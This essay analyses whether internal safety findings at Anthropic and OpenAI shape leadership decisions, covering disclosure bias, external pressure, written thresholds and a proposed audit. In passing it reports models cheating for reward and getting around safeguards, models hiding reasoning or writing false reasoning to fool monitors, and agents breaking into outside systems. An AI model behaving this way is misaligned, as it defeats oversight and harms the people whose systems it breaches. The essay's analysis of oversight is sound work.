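In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies. They told her that, two months after Astra's release, many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would put profits first, and several felt that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

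The sources gave two main technical reasons. Models trained by trial and reward get better at cheating for a higher score, including by getting around safeguards. The most advanced models also sometimes hide their reasoning, or write a false version that satisfies the people monitoring it. This second behavior continues the trend OpenAI had reported in Astra.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. As an example, the spokesperson said Anthropic had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow more security work.

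Two dozen sources can't show what share of the companies' thousands of employees agree, and people with strong worries are more likely to talk to a reporter. The article does not describe a particular finding that leaders rejected. The models had not been released, so leaders may have shared the concern and been acting on it. But employees who trusted leaders to keep doing so would have had less reason to speak to the press.

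Anthropic's point about internal use is a good one, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so before any release. A committee that reviews only launches would have had no reason to stop them. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic staff were already using an unreleased model heavily for coding and other work in August. A company that keeps a model in-house because of a dangerous finding still has to decide what the model may do there.

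### What the cases can prove

Companies mostly choose which of these decisions to disclose, and they have more reason to publicise cautious ones. For example, a company might have 20 serious findings in a year, and its leaders might act on 5. If the public hears about 80 percent of those 5 and 10 percent of the other 15, it learns of 4 findings that changed a decision and, on average, 1.5 that did not. Leaders would seem to act on 73 percent of serious findings, when the true figure is 25 percent. The GPT-4o case became public because millions of people could see the fault, unlike a flaw that appears only in an internal test.

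Late disclosure can also make comparisons between companies misleading. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI looked more cautious than Anthropic because it had announced a pause, while Anthropic maintained that its own safeguards made one unnecessary (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). On 31 August, Anthropic revealed that it, too, had suspended some tests after its models broke into outside systems, and had paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks.

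It is also easy to mistake an ordinary decision for a cautious one. Anthropic does not plan to release the internal model it calls Model 2, but it told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it never intends to sell. Model 2 belongs in the table only if someone at Anthropic wanted to release it and a safety finding stopped them.

Outside pressure also makes it hard to tell how much safety findings influenced a decision, especially for Astra. During the pause, OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and had just lost several safety leaders. The US government was designing a voluntary review of new models, and OpenAI told the White House about the delay. Members of Congress were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill (Office of Rep. Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026). Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought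 OpenAI was making a real effort, but he also thought more researchers would have left without a pause.

These pressures did not all favour caution. A planned share sale gives a company reason to avoid a scandal, but also to launch its best product quickly. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically (Fortune, 2026), yet its later post describes the two-week training pause as a response to the break-in. The break-in probably did more than any internal report to prompt that pause. The Astra tests then gave OpenAI a separate reason to extend and tighten the restrictions.

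Sometimes the government forces a company's decision. In June 2026 Anthropic disabled two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* quotes the company's explanation that a US directive had barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using them. Administration officials said Anthropic had failed to honour an executive order on cybersecurity (Axios, *They screwed us*, 2026). The shutdown is therefore not evidence that Anthropic's leaders listen to its safety researchers.

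Even when a finding clearly caused a delay, it can be hard to tell which of the company's structures led it to act on the finding. When OpenAI paused work on Astra, it had a written threshold, an advisory group, a board committee and newly merged research and safety teams. Any one of these might have been enough to bring about the pause, or the chief executive might have made the same choice without them.

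OpenAI treated two findings about Astra very differently within the same few weeks. Astra's hacking ability crossed a written threshold, and OpenAI restricted work on it within a day. Its reduced monitorability had no comparable threshold, and OpenAI published the finding but still released the model. OpenAI also had no rule that would have delayed GPT-4o because of testers' unease. This suggests that agreeing in advance on what a finding will trigger matters a good deal, although Astra's hacking ability was also the more immediate danger and rested on stronger evidence.

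If so, Anthropic's move away from such a commitment matters. The company had promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it withdrew that promise in February 2026, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards. The argument has some merit, but withdrawing the promise leaves an Anthropic researcher less able to point to a rule that requires her leaders to stop.

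An outside auditor could gather better evidence by starting with findings rather than decisions. The auditor could draw 20 serious findings at random from a company's internal records for the past year and trace who received each one, who decided what to do, and what changed. If leaders had acted on 15 of them, the share of all serious findings they acted on that year would probably be between 51 and 91 percent. That range is wide, but the sample would include findings the company had never planned to mention. OpenAI could start by publishing the dates and lengths of its committee's two formal delays, and the number of releases the committee reviewed without asking for a delay.
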